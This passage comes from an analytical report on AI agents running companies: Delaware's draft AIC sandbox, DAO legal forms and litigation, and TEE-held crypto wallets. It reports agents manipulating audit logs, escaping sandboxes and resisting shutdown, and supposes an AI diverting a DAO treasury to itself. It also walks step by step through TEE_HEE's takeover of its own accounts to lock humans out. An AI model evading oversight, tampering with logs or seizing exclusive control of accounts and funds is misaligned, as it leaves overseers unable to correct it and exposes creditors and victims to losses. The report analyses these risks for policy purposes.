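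The phrase "can derive" covers a great deal for a language model trained on much of the internet. A company can probably rebut the presumption, but the draft doesn't explain how. The law firm Fasken is also unsure how these rules would work in practice (*AI In The Boardroom E5*, 2026).

### Admission, supervision and expiry

A committee with ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General, the state's Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission would also have votes. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the Secretary of State would appoint the remaining two voting members. Four legislators would sit on the committee without votes.

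Applicants must describe the risks to customers and the public, prove that they have enough capital, and swear that they can shut the agent down. They can also request exemptions from Delaware rules and licenses, though an agency can veto an exemption from a rule it administers. Criminal and consumer protection laws always apply. Nobody can appeal the committee's decision on an application.

An approved AIC could test its service only with other entities, not individual consumers. It would first have to disclose the member's name and liability protection, the date the test ends, where to complain, and that Delaware does not endorse it. The required disclosures do not include a plain statement that an AI makes the decisions, but the company's name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it. A business that deals with the AIC after receiving these disclosures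 would accept Delaware's Court of Chancery as the only forum for disputes.

Banking is the only line of business the draft rules out. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded that it could but said he didn't believe a company would do it.

The main limit on the agent's authority is the statement of purpose, a reasonably detailed description of the business in the public certificate. An AIC has no power to act outside that purpose. According to Fasken, each AIC's AI must also have limits encoded in it and check every planned activity against them. The June text contains no such duty, so it may come from a later version.

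The agent must document each action in a signed record. The member must keep the test records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after leaving the program, and officials can inspect them on request. But the agent writes its own log. Fasken mentions recent reports of agents manipulating audit logs, and asks how anyone can verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence.

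The Secretary of State, or a designee, can suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve. Either official would need reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, a deceptive practice or activity outside the approved purpose, or a belief that the activity harms the state or its residents. The participant can appeal to the committee but no further. Creditors and the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that lacks capital or breaks the law.

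Each test must finish within 24 months, and the program ends after 30. The act expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it. The draft doesn't specify how the expiry would affect unfinished business. For example, some people with claims against a dissolved AIC would have three years from a published notice to sue, and for most companies that period would end after the act expired.

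### If the member dies or disappears

An ordinary Delaware LLC has 90 days to replace its last member, but an AIC would dissolve as soon as it had no member, including when its last member died. The operating agreement could not change this rule, so Bayern's method of writing in a longer period would fail.

The dead member's legal representative may then wind up the company, pay its debts and distribute what is left. The draft directs the remainder to "the member", who is dead, so it would presumably go to the estate. The heirs cannot simply inherit the AIC and keep it running. The same happens to an AIC whose member is a company if that company dissolves or goes bankrupt, even if the AIC is profitable.

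Dissolving a company does not shut down the AI agent that runs it. The draft relies on the applicant's sworn statement that it can terminate the agent, but in this case the applicant is gone. The representative may wind up the company but does not have to, although the Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver. If nobody with access to the systems steps in, the agent could keep trading for a company that legally exists only to close.

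The draft forbids an AIC from being the member of another AIC but does not forbid a memberless LLC from being one. The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose would need identifiable human owners, whereas an AIC needs only a qualifying Delaware entity as its member. A founder could therefore form an LLC, have it admitted to the program, create an AIC, and then withdraw from the LLC under an agreement that lets the LLC continue without members. The AIC's certificate would remain accurate because it names the LLC.

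An indirect loop also seems possible. After the AIC is formed, it could become the only member of the LLC that owns it. The two companies would then own each other, much as in LoPucki's dyad, without any AIC directly owning another AIC.

Under both structures, the member must still designate an individual as its representative, but that person needs no share of the profits and could be a hired nominee. The committee could refuse such an application, or remove the company later, as contrary to public policy. But it would first have to notice the arrangement, and the draft has no express duty to report a change in who owns the member. Requiring that a living person ultimately own the member would close this gap.

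### A $100,000 company and a $2 million loss

Suppose an LLC sets up an AIC to buy parts for factories. The AIC has $100,000 in cash, no debts and no insurance. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum capital, which in this example is $50,000. The agent orders the wrong valves, a customer's production line stops for weeks, and a court awards the customer $2 million.

The AIC owes the whole sum but can pay only about $100,000. Under the draft, the AIC's debts are its own, so the customer cannot collect the other $1.9 million from the member on the basis of membership alone. If the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when it made the mistake, the customer also cannot argue that it was merely the member's agent or instrument.

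The AIC passes the numerical parts of that test because its cash exceeds the minimum and its assets exceed its debts plus the minimum. But it must also have sufficient capital for its business. The customer could argue that $100,000 is not enough for a company whose ordinary mistakes can cost millions, and the member would find out only after the loss whether a judge agreed.

Another clause could still make the member pay, because it requires the member to add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce that duty. After the judgment, the AIC needs more than $2.05 million in assets to cover the debt and the minimum. It has $100,000, so the member would owe just over $1.95 million. The customer could then collect in full, and limited liability would give the member very little protection.

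The member would point to the liability section, which protects it from the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". It could also dissolve the AIC immediately and argue that a company that is closing no longer needs to stay capitalized. The draft does not settle which clause prevails, and the difference is worth $1.9 million to the customer.

| Situation | The AIC pays | The member loses | The customer bears |
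|---|---|---|---|
| The AIC had enough capital when it acted, and the court reads the top-up duty narrowly | $100,000 | Its $100,000 investment | $1.9 million |
| The court enforces the top-up duty in full | $2 million, mostly with new money from the member | About $2 million | Nothing |
| The AIC had too little capital when it acted, and the court reads the top-up duty narrowly | $100,000 | Its investment, plus up to $1.9 million if the customer proves that the AIC was its agent or instrument | Whatever the customer cannot recover from the member |
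| The top-up duty applies but the member has no money | $100,000 | Its investment | $1.9 million |

The member would lose its protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it let the AIC operate outside its stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" to include violations that the member did not know about but should have. The member would also remain responsible for its own conduct under other law, so a company that deployed an agent it knew to be faulty might still be liable.

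The customer in this example received the disclosures and could have asked for a guarantee. If one of the valves had burst and injured a factory worker, the worker would have had no warning and no chance to negotiate, but would face the same limits on collecting. The draft allows an AIC to buy liability insurance but doesn't require it.

### A visible defendant or a poorer one

John Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, have made the public case for the AIC. Nay co-wrote the *Science* article on AI and company law, and his company, Norm Ai, leads the state's partnership with industry on the plan. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) repeats the *Science* article's argument about giving victims a defined target. It adds that officials could watch AICs operate with capital behind them and could shut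 them down. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect that if the United States doesn't give this activity a careful legal home, it will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because most agents already have an owner whom a victim can sue. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, says agents already make transactions for which no one is clearly accountable when things go wrong. His example is Morgan Stanley, which he says lets AI agents use stock trading platforms. But Morgan Stanley would be the obvious defendant if one of its own agents placed a disastrous order. Moving that agent into an AIC would give the victim a new defendant with much less money.

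David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar objection. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* reports that he called the plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the plan aims to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. But Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to take part.

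Two other law professors disagree about how much protection the shield would give. Andrew Baker of the University of California expects it to be "overly generous" and sees no well-developed policy reason for it, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an*. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton questions whether the form would provide the intended protection at all. The valve example gives some support to both. Baker is right if courts read the top-up duty narrowly, and Lipton's doubt is justified if they enforce it in full.

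Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, thinks the shield will encourage companies to use riskier models. Suppose an agent's strategy earns $200,000 in nine years out of ten and loses $2 million in the tenth. The strategy loses an average of $20,000 a year, but a member whose losses are capped at $100,000 still gains an average of $170,000 a year. Any limited liability company creates this incentive, but critics cited by Fasken point out that human managers, unlike an AI agent, also have jobs and reputations to lose.

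Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm these companies could cause. He hopes officials would keep hazardous businesses out but finds little in the proposal to show that they would. Subcommittee members say they want participants who will help Delawareans, and have named financial technology, education and healthcare, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. None of these fields is low-risk, and the draft doesn't limit the committee to them.

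OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month that Delaware announced the plan. State senator Stephanie Hansen, who had praised the sandbox when it began, told WHYY that such incidents gave her "a lot of pause". Callahan answered that those agents had escaped from technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware proposes a legal one. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code. They are different, but the legal sandbox also depends on a technical control, because the member must swear that it can terminate its agent. An agent that could escape a sealed test environment might also defeat a shutdown.

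The sponsors' argument about testing is better. Logs from real AICs would give legislators evidence they now lack, and the expiry dates make a mistake easier to undo. But the evidence would come from an unusual group, because only companies willing to identify themselves, put up capital and accept inspection would join. An operator who prefers an anonymous wallet on a foreign server would have little reason to apply. The sandbox could show how supervised agents behave, but it probably wouldn't bring many others under supervision.

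### Money, the Oversight Committee and the January session

Delaware also has a financial interest in the plan. It earns more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, from the more than 2 million companies that have their legal home there. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new entity form would be a huge benefit to the state's revenues and that she wants to be able to move AICs out of the sandbox and into permanent law. The pilot itself would earn very little, because each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, and 20,000 of them would add only 1 percent to that $2 billion.

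In late October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Governor Meyer. Comer feared that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, and that hidden interests could use the rules to lock out competitors. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*, he set a deadline of 9 November for documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs".

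Meyer dismissed the timing, five days before an election, and said the state would wait until the political climate was calmer. Richards, Layton & Finger replied that practicing lawyers have always helped write Delaware's company statutes. Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee, stressed that the plan is a controlled trial in which AICs would not deal with the general public. She also said an attorney would review the AICs' logs, though the June text provides only for inspection by officials.

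These replies do not address Comer's complaint about secrecy. The Department of State had declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai. Delaware Public Media later found that Delaware had paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. The amount is small, but Nay was also publicly promoting the law with the official who would chair the admission committee.

The draft carries the heading of the 153rd General Assembly, whose session ended on 1 July 2026, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026). After Comer's letter arrived, Griffith said that the full AI Commission had questions about the text and had not yet sent it to the governor or the legislature. At the end of November, the proposal was still waiting for legislators to return in January 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it will need votes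 from three-fifths of the members of each house.

### Would a ban on AI personhood stop an AI-run LLC?

Delaware is considering letting AI agents run companies, but Idaho, Utah and two other states have banned legal personhood for AI. The Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office.

A ban on AI personhood alone would probably not stop an AI-run LLC because, as in Bayern's scheme, the company, not the program, is the legal person. For the same reason, a rule against AI owning property would not affect a wallet or warehouse that belongs to the company. Even an LLC with no members could comply with both rules, since neither requires a company to have a human owner.

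A ban on holding corporate office is more of an obstacle because it would prevent Ohio from copying the AIC, whose manager must be an AI agent. An ordinary Ohio LLC could try to avoid the ban by naming a human manager who approves whatever the program decides. The result would depend on whether courts looked at the manager's title or at who actually made the decisions.

Ohio would have more trouble with an AIC from Delaware, because the internal affairs doctrine would normally leave the choice of manager to Delaware law. The sandbox waives only Delaware's licensing and other rules, so Ohio's would still apply. An injured Ohioan could probably rely on Ohio law to hold the AIC liable, but under the draft, Delaware law determines whether the member must also pay.

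As an Ohio company, Aineko would be directly subject to such a ban. If Manfred is formally its manager, the company would have to replace him. If Conder or another person has the title, Manfred might be able to keep making every decision.

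## Decentralized autonomous organizations as holders of assets

Delaware's AIC would have one owner, named on a public certificate. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, may have thousands of members known only by their wallet addresses, and it keeps its money in software that no officer controls alone. In most DAOs, people make the decisions and only the execution is automatic, although the name suggests an organization that runs itself.

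### From a vote to a payment

A DAO keeps its money in a treasury, one or more smart contracts that release funds only under conditions written in their code. People vote with tokens, which they buy, earn or receive free and can usually sell. One token normally carries one vote.

Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens and a treasury of $50 million, and someone wants it to pay a developer $200,000. In a fully automated DAO, the payment typically takes five steps.

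1. A token holder submits a proposal containing the exact payment instruction. Most DAOs require the proposer to have a minimum number of votes.
2. After a short delay, the contract records how many votes each address has. Tokens bought later don't count for this proposal.
3. Holders vote over several days, or delegates vote for them. A holder who delegates gives away the vote but keeps the token.
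4. The proposal passes if more tokens vote for it than against it and the votes in favor reach a minimum called a quorum, say 400,000.
5. After a waiting period, anyone can trigger the payment. The contract sends the money without a treasurer's signature.

Many DAOs do not carry out votes automatically. Members vote on an ordinary website, and a small committee carries out the result, with several of its members signing each transaction. The committee can refuse to sign, so it has the final say over the treasury.

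Even in a fully automated DAO, the token holders decide how to use the treasury. They can vote to pay themselves from it or to buy back tokens with it, and they can sell their tokens, whose price partly reflects what the treasury holds. This makes them residual claimants in practice, even if the tokens carry no formal right to a dividend.

A few holders usually have most of the votes in a DAO. In 2022 the analytics firm Chainalysis examined ten major DAOs and found that less than 1 percent of token holders had 90 percent of the voting power. An address does not always correspond to one person, because an exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers and one person may use many wallets. But early allocations of tokens can often be traced to known people. According to a lawsuit against Lido DAO, which runs a large crypto staking service, 64 percent of its tokens went to founders and early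 investors. These figures show that small groups of people can often control both a DAO's decisions and its money, but they would not reveal an AI that held tokens on its own account.

### Five legal forms

If a DAO is not registered as a legal entity, its members can be liable for its debts. Several governments have therefore created legal forms that protect members and let the DAO own property in its own name. None of the five forms below requires every member to be human.

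| Form | Limits on who can be a member | Can code manage it? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC | At least one member; a natural person must control the DAO | Only together with the members, and the code must be upgradable | End of its term, a members' vote, an event named in its code or documents, a year without action, no lawful purpose, no natural person in control, or the withdrawal of all members |
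| Wyoming nonprofit association (DUNA) | At least 100 members, which can include companies | Yes, wholly or partly, and the code can be unchangeable | The method in its own rules, a members' vote if the rules provide none, a court order, or a fall below 100 members if it cannot continue as an ordinary nonprofit association |
| Tennessee decentralized organization | At least one member | Yes, if the code can be amended | End of its term, a vote if members manage it, an event named in its code or documents, a year without action, or a state order for lack of a lawful purpose |
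| Utah limited liability DAO | At least one member; one organizer and the legal representative must be human | Partly; decisions must be spread among multiple persons | No fixed end; its by-laws and then Utah's LLC act fill the gaps |
| Marshall Islands DAO LLC | At least one member; beneficial owners must supply passport details | Yes | End of its term, a members' vote, an event named in its code or documents, the resignation of all members, or a registrar's order for lack of a lawful purpose or of a natural person in control |

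The statutes use the word "person" for members. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) defines the word with a list that runs from individuals and corporations to "any other legal commercial entity" but does not include software. An AI agent therefore could not be a member, but an LLC whose decisions it makes could be.

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 852* lets a smart contract manage an organization, but defines a smart contract as an event-driven program that executes on a distributed ledger. A large language model would not qualify because it runs on ordinary servers. A founder could get around this by deploying a simple contract that executes any instruction signed with the AI agent's key. The contract would formally be the manager, while the AI made the decisions.

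Tennessee's act doesn't require a natural person to be in control. If the code conflicts with the company's articles, the code usually prevails, whereas in the Marshall Islands the company's formal documents override the code.

Utah comes closest to requiring human participation. The Utah Legislature's *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Amendments* (2023) defines a DAO as an organization whose rules enable "individuals" to coordinate, and requires at least one organizer to be an individual. The DAO must also have an individual as its legal representative to handle procedural matters outside the blockchain, but the representative need not own tokens or share in the profits. Somebody who receives unsolicited governance tokens becomes a member only by taking part in governance. Utah amended the act in March 2024, according to LegiScan's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act Amendments*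 (2024).

The Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* (2022), as later amended, requires a DAO to report its beneficial owners when it forms and every year afterward. In the consolidated text, this covers any member with at least 25 percent of the membership interests or votes, or whoever has effective control if no member reaches that level. The report must give each owner's legal name, date of birth, address, passport number and relevant wallets, so an AI that held 30 percent of the tokens could not truthfully complete it.

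### Can Wyoming dissolve a DAO that no person controls?

The 2021 text of the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* recognized an "algorithmically managed" type of DAO, managed by the smart contract alone. The Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022) proposed removing that type and requiring human control. Under the current rule, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-109* (2026), management belongs to the members, or to the members and any applicable smart contracts.

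Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyo. Stat. § 17-31-114* (2021), as amended in 2022, a DAO "shall be dissolved" when it is no longer under the control of at least one natural person. Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-114* (2026) shows that the rule is still in force. Any interested party can ask a court to dissolve the DAO, and the court must do so if it finds that no natural person controls it. Enforcement therefore depends on someone noticing the loss of control and bringing a case.

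The section doesn't define "control" or "interested party". One person with the power to replace the code would probably satisfy the rule, even if they never used that power. The DAO must also file a statement that it intends to dissolve, which an agent trying to stay in business would be unlikely to do. The 2021 text let Wyoming's secretary of state dissolve a DAO directly for lack of a lawful purpose, but the current section leaves contested cases to the courts. In the Marshall Islands, by contrast, the registrar can order the dissolution of a DAO that no natural person controls.

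The rule is also easy to avoid, because it applies only to companies that choose DAO status, and the supplement leaves the law for ordinary Wyoming LLCs unchanged. A founder who wants a company without human control could form an ordinary LLC, perhaps one with no members, and give its software a crypto wallet.

A decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) in Wyoming does not have to be controlled by humans. It can have fully unchangeable code and no administrators, and it lasts indefinitely unless its rules provide otherwise. It needs 100 members but does not have to keep a list of them. Based on the statute's text alone, 100 LLCs whose decisions all came from one AI might meet the membership requirement, though a court could doubt that they had joined "by mutual consent" for a common purpose.

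A DUNA may run a profitable business but cannot pay dividends. It must use its profits for its nonprofit purpose, although it can pay members reasonable compensation for services, including voting. While it operates, a DUNA with human members is therefore much like a charity, in that people direct it but nobody is entitled to its profits. The members can normally vote to dissolve it, however, and they then share what remains unless its rules or other laws direct the money elsewhere. If nobody can receive the money, it goes to the state's unclaimed property system.

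The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), effective 1 July 2026, revised these rules without adding a test of human control. One change requires a DUNA being wound up to also follow any federal law that directs its assets to a similar nonprofit. The Alabama Legislature passed a bill for its own version of the form, *SB277* (2026).

### When a DAO has no legal form

Most of these statutes protect only DAOs that register or elect to use them. Crowdfund Insider's *Tennessee Follows Wyoming to Become Second State to Recognize DAOs* quotes the lawyer Chris Sloan, who warns that token holders in an unregistered DAO could in theory be liable for its debts even if a smart contract acted without human intervention. Two later cases in the federal court in San Francisco support that warning to some extent.

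The first concerned Ooki DAO, which ran a platform for leveraged crypto trading. Its founders had built the platform through a company and handed control to the DAO in 2021. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, settled with the founders and sued the DAO for offering illegal trades and failing to register. The CFTC described the DAO as an unincorporated association of the token holders who had voted on its proposals.

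Judge William Orrick ruled in December 2022 that the CFTC could sue Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association. The agency had delivered the lawsuit through the DAO's help chat and online forum, and had also served the two founders. The DAO never appeared in court. In June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment that fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

The judgment is against the association and does not order any particular voter to pay. But in its separate settlement with the founders, the CFTC treated them as personally liable because they were members who had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented because she thought basing liability on voting would discourage people from taking part in governance. If she is right, cautious people will stop voting first, leaving more of the decisions to participants who don't fear a lawsuit, and these could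 include software.

In the second case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a man who had lost money on Lido's tokens claimed they were unregistered securities. Lido had no legal form, so the court had to decide whether it could be sued. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership even if they never meant to, and every partner is personally liable for its debts.

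In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria held that the complaint plausibly described Lido DAO as a general partnership. He let the case continue against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because the complaint alleged that they had taken a meaningful part in running it. He dismissed a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the allegations about its role were insufficient. The ruling came early in the case and assumed that the alleged facts were true. It did not establish that every token holder is a partner.

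Participation matters in both cases, but the CFTC relied on voting, while Chhabria looked at involvement in the business as a whole. Neither theory helps a victim much if the only participants are AI agents without owners, because a partnership needs at least two persons and present law doesn't count software as a person. The victim would have to look for a developer, a deployer or a human who still held tokens.

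### An AI delegate, an AI majority and lost keys

Suppose first that the holders of 6 million of the example DAO's 10 million tokens delegate their votes to an AI, which reads every proposal and can decide any vote by itself. The DAO still has owners, because the holders keep their tokens, remain entitled to whatever the DAO distributes and can take back their votes. If the DAO has no legal form, the holders might also be liable for its debts. A holder who had delegated every vote could argue that they took no part in running the business, but a creditor could reply that choosing the delegate was participation.

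However, withdrawing a delegation does not affect proposals for which the contract has already recorded the votes. An AI with 6 million delegated votes could propose sending the DAO's entire $50 million treasury to its own wallet, and the holders would have to withdraw their delegations during the short delay before the votes are recorded. If they missed that chance, they would still see the transfer coming during the waiting period before payment, but they might have no way to prevent it. The AI would then control the treasury even though the DAO still had human owners.

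Suppose the AI itself holds the 6 million tokens. If a company operates the AI and can take its tokens, the company controls the DAO. If the AI has no owner, nobody can outvote it, and whether the DAO is ownerless depends on the holders of the other 4 million tokens. They can't direct the DAO, but they have a claim on its surplus. As long as they can enforce that claim, in court or through code that pays every holder automatically, the DAO is not ownerless. If the AI can divert all the money to itself and nobody can stop it, the DAO is ownerless in practice, regardless of the minority's formal rights.

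The legal form affects how easily the minority can enforce its claim. In Wyoming, the AI's majority would be strong evidence that no natural person controls the DAO LLC, and the minority holders would be obvious candidates to petition for its dissolution on that ground. In Tennessee, they would need a different ground. An AI majority would also be hard to reconcile with Utah's rule that decision-making must be spread among multiple persons.

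In all of these jurisdictions, the smart contract would count the AI's 6 million votes, but the law might not recognize the AI as a member entitled to cast them. A court could declare the resulting decisions invalid but might be unable to reverse a payment on the blockchain. If the DAO had no legal form, the human minority might face claims for losses that the AI's decisions caused, although holders who stayed passive would have a better defense after the Lido ruling.

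In the third case, every token holder has lost their keys. The treasury still contains $50 million, but nobody can vote to spend it. The holders may have a legal claim to the money but cannot enforce it, and any creditors would also have trouble collecting. This is the clearest example of ownerless wealth, but it doesn't involve an ownerless agent, because a locked treasury makes no decisions and earns nothing unless its code already provides for it. That would change if the holders had earlier given an AI standing permission to trade with the treasury. The AI could keep trading, and nobody could change its instructions or collect the profits.

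The law would require this DAO to dissolve while its software could still run. A Wyoming DAO LLC must dissolve after a year without approving a proposal or taking any action, and Tennessee has the same rule. The former holders could ask a Wyoming court for an order, but an order can't recreate a private key. Wyoming's requirement that the code be upgradable might not help either, since an upgrade often needs a vote by the same token holders. If an AI kept trading under its standing permission, its trades might count as action by the DAO and prevent dissolution for inactivity, but the lack of human control would remain a ground for dissolution.

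### What DAO treasuries hold

DeepDAO, a website that adds up the treasuries of thousands of DAOs, showed totals above $20 billion at several points in 2024 and 2025. The total changes with crypto prices, so these figures are only a rough guide to its level in late 2026.

Much of this money may not be available to spend. DAOs often hold large amounts of their own tokens, which resemble shares that a company has created but not yet sold. A treasury with $10 million in dollar-backed coins and 40 million of its own tokens, priced at $5 each, would appear to hold $210 million. Trying to sell all those tokens would probably make the price collapse long before the DAO raised the other $200 million.

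The larger problem is that the total measures DAO holdings, and most DAOs have human token holders who can direct the money and benefit from it. Counting this money as ownerless would be like counting a listed company's cash as ownerless because no single shareholder can spend it. The total also leaves out any agent that keeps its money in an ordinary wallet outside any DAO.

Some treasuries counted in the total may be beyond anyone's reach, but the blockchain doesn't show which ones, because a holder who has lost a key looks the same as one who still has it but hasn't voted for three years.

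## Crypto wallets that only the software can open

If an AI agent generates a wallet's key itself and no person sees it, only the agent can spend the money. It needs no company, members or votes to do so. By contrast, when a DAO's members have lost their keys, nobody can spend its money.

People who build such wallets often say that no human controls the agent. They can come close to proving that no human controls the key, but it is much harder to prove the same for everything else the agent needs, such as a model, a server and a currency that others will accept.

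### What an ordinary owner keeps

Most AI agents that handle cryptocurrency are much less independent than this. Wu (2026) reports in *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, that most deployments include preset guardrails such as spending limits and approved sets of actions. For example, a shop owner might put $2,000 in a wallet and let an agent spend up to $100 a day with five suppliers. If the agent buys the wrong things, the owner can lower the limit, withdraw the agent's permission or move the money elsewhere.

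The agent might not hold the key itself. A reply to *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, suggests leaving the key with a commercial cloud service that signs transactions at the agent's request. The owner decides what the service may sign and can restrict the agent to certain regions.

Even if an owner removed every limit and promised never to interfere, nobody else could check that promise, because a person who has seen a key may have kept a copy. The alternative is to make sure that no person ever sees the key.

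### How a program becomes the only holder of a key

A trusted execution environment makes this possible in five steps.

1. The developer publishes the agent's code. Anyone can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the code changes.
2. A server loads the code into its TEE, where even the server's administrator can't read or alter it.
3. The program generates a private key inside the TEE and works out the matching wallet address. It releases the address and keeps the key.
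4. The processor signs a certificate containing the code's hash and the wallet address, a step known as remote attestation. An outsider can check the signature against the chip maker's public key, and the hash against the published code.
5. People send money to the address. To make a payment, the program signs a transaction inside the TEE and sends out only the signed result.

The certificate proves that a particular program created a particular wallet, but not that the program is harmless or that its developer has given up all influence. The processor will certify the code even if it contains an instruction to send the developer the key later. Somebody has to read the code to check for this, and even then they can't tell from it what a language model will buy.

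When the code is secret, a verifier learns only that some program ran correctly, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of academic and industry researchers, issued this review in June 2026 and revised it in August. The review describes a possible remedy in which a language model inspects the secret code inside a TEE and publishes a score tied to the code's hash. It is an open question whether a developer could write code that fools the model.

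*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* lists other ways to protect a key. A user could split it among several servers that each run a copy of the agent and can sign only together. Or the key could stay on the user's phone, which would sign only after receiving a mathematical proof that the agreed code had produced the transaction. Such proofs still take a great deal of computation to generate for large models.

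In each of these designs, the user supplies the key, wants to protect it from whoever runs the server, and remains the principal. The same hardware can therefore support a wallet with or without a human owner, depending on whether a human had the key before the program did.

### Seven days with TEE_HEE

Nous Research, an AI company, tried to exclude the human owner in an experiment with people from Teleport and Flashbots, which work on blockchain infrastructure. They gave an AI agent called TEE_HEE an account on X, the email account linked to it, and an Ethereum wallet. The agent posted every 30 minutes and could send and receive ether, Ethereum's currency.

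The team wanted to solve what it calls the "mechanical turk problem", after the 18th-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Its example was Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous for promoting a joke cryptocurrency. A human had to copy the chatbot's output and post it to X, so followers could not tell whether he had changed anything.

The wallet was the easy part, because the program could generate the wallet's key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on an Intel processor. The X account was harder, because X lets people reset passwords and stay logged in on several devices. The handover took four steps.

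1. The team gave the program the email account's password. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one it had generated itself. The team had chosen the email provider Cock.li because it allows accounts that nobody can recover without the password.
2. The program logged in to X through an automated browser, replaced that password too, and linked the X account to the email account it now controlled.
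3. It removed any phone number, disconnected every app and logged out all other sessions, since any of these could have let a human back in.
4. It obtained an access token, which let it post through X's software interface without using the browser.

Immediately after the password reset, the TEE produced a certificate containing the X account's name. The published code allowed this only after the program had taken over the account, so the certificate was evidence that the humans no longer had access. The program ran in a virtual machine with no remote login, and an administrator could affect it only by stopping the whole machine.

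To verify this, an observer had to read the code and compare its hash with the one in the certificate. The announcement ends with links to the code and the attestation, but it still has "TODO" in several places where links to the evidence should be.

The program was set to print the account credentials, seven days after launch, to a log that the team could read. The team could then take the accounts back or pass them to another AI. The announcement doesn't mention releasing the wallet's key.

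Even during those seven days, the agent depended on people in several ways. The team had written its code and could unplug the only machine it ran on. The language model ran outside the TEE, so the program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models. The team trusted OpenRouter to return genuine answers. X could presumably also have suspended the agent's account.

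The experiment showed that software can take exclusive control of an ordinary online account as well as a wallet. But TEE_HEE's creators had arranged to get the accounts back, so the handover was meant to be temporary. They also reported no income, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can support itself.

### Why people build agents they can't control

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed eight people with experience deploying agents like this about why they want them. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Most of the interviewees worked for blockchain companies as developers, founders or managers, and one was an academic. The study also used eight recorded talks and panels from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum, whose speakers included Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin. One researcher sorted the transcripts by theme, and the others reviewed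 the work.

The main motive for these wallets was distrust of other people. Founders of crypto projects sometimes sell all their tokens at once and leave other buyers with the losses. One interviewee said that people trust agents in these markets because an agent holds the keys, so nobody will dump the tokens. Another said that people who deposit money with an agent can know it has no back door only if it runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and each decision is proven cryptographically. Some interviewees also disliked giving so much power to any single company.

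These are good reasons to keep a founder away from the money, but they don't justify trusting a language model with it. A TEE that stops the founder from stealing can also stop them from correcting a mistake. Hu and colleagues see this as the central dilemma, because a kill switch would make the agent safer but put a human back in control.

One interviewee had worked on Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents running in TEEs issue their own tokens and create new agents. Without using one agent's key, pranksters or attackers influenced it by flooding its feed with posts about "Betty's token" until it believed it owned some. The project later added a kill switch that stops an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. Another interviewee warned that an agent in a TEE is hard to stop unless the developer planned for it, and that it is hard to prove afterward that the agent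 will never restart.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a deployer can't shut down an agent on this kind of infrastructure, but three of their eight interviewees said that cutting off services such as data feeds and model access would disable an agent. One of the three said most of today's agents would collapse. The paper also presents Truth Terminal as an agent that ran its own X account, whereas Nous Research cited it as an agent that needed a human to post for it.

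The sample was small, and the researchers recruited many participants through other participants. The study helps explain what builders want, but it can't show how many such agents exist or how independent they are. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous* gives a reason for caution about both. It describes a separate IC3 paper that surveyed more than 1,900 projects and found that most AI-agent crypto platforms showed no clear evidence of agents executing trades autonomously.

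### Who could still stop it, steer it or take its money?

Even if an agent has the only copy of its key, at least five other parties may still have power over the agent, though not always the same power.

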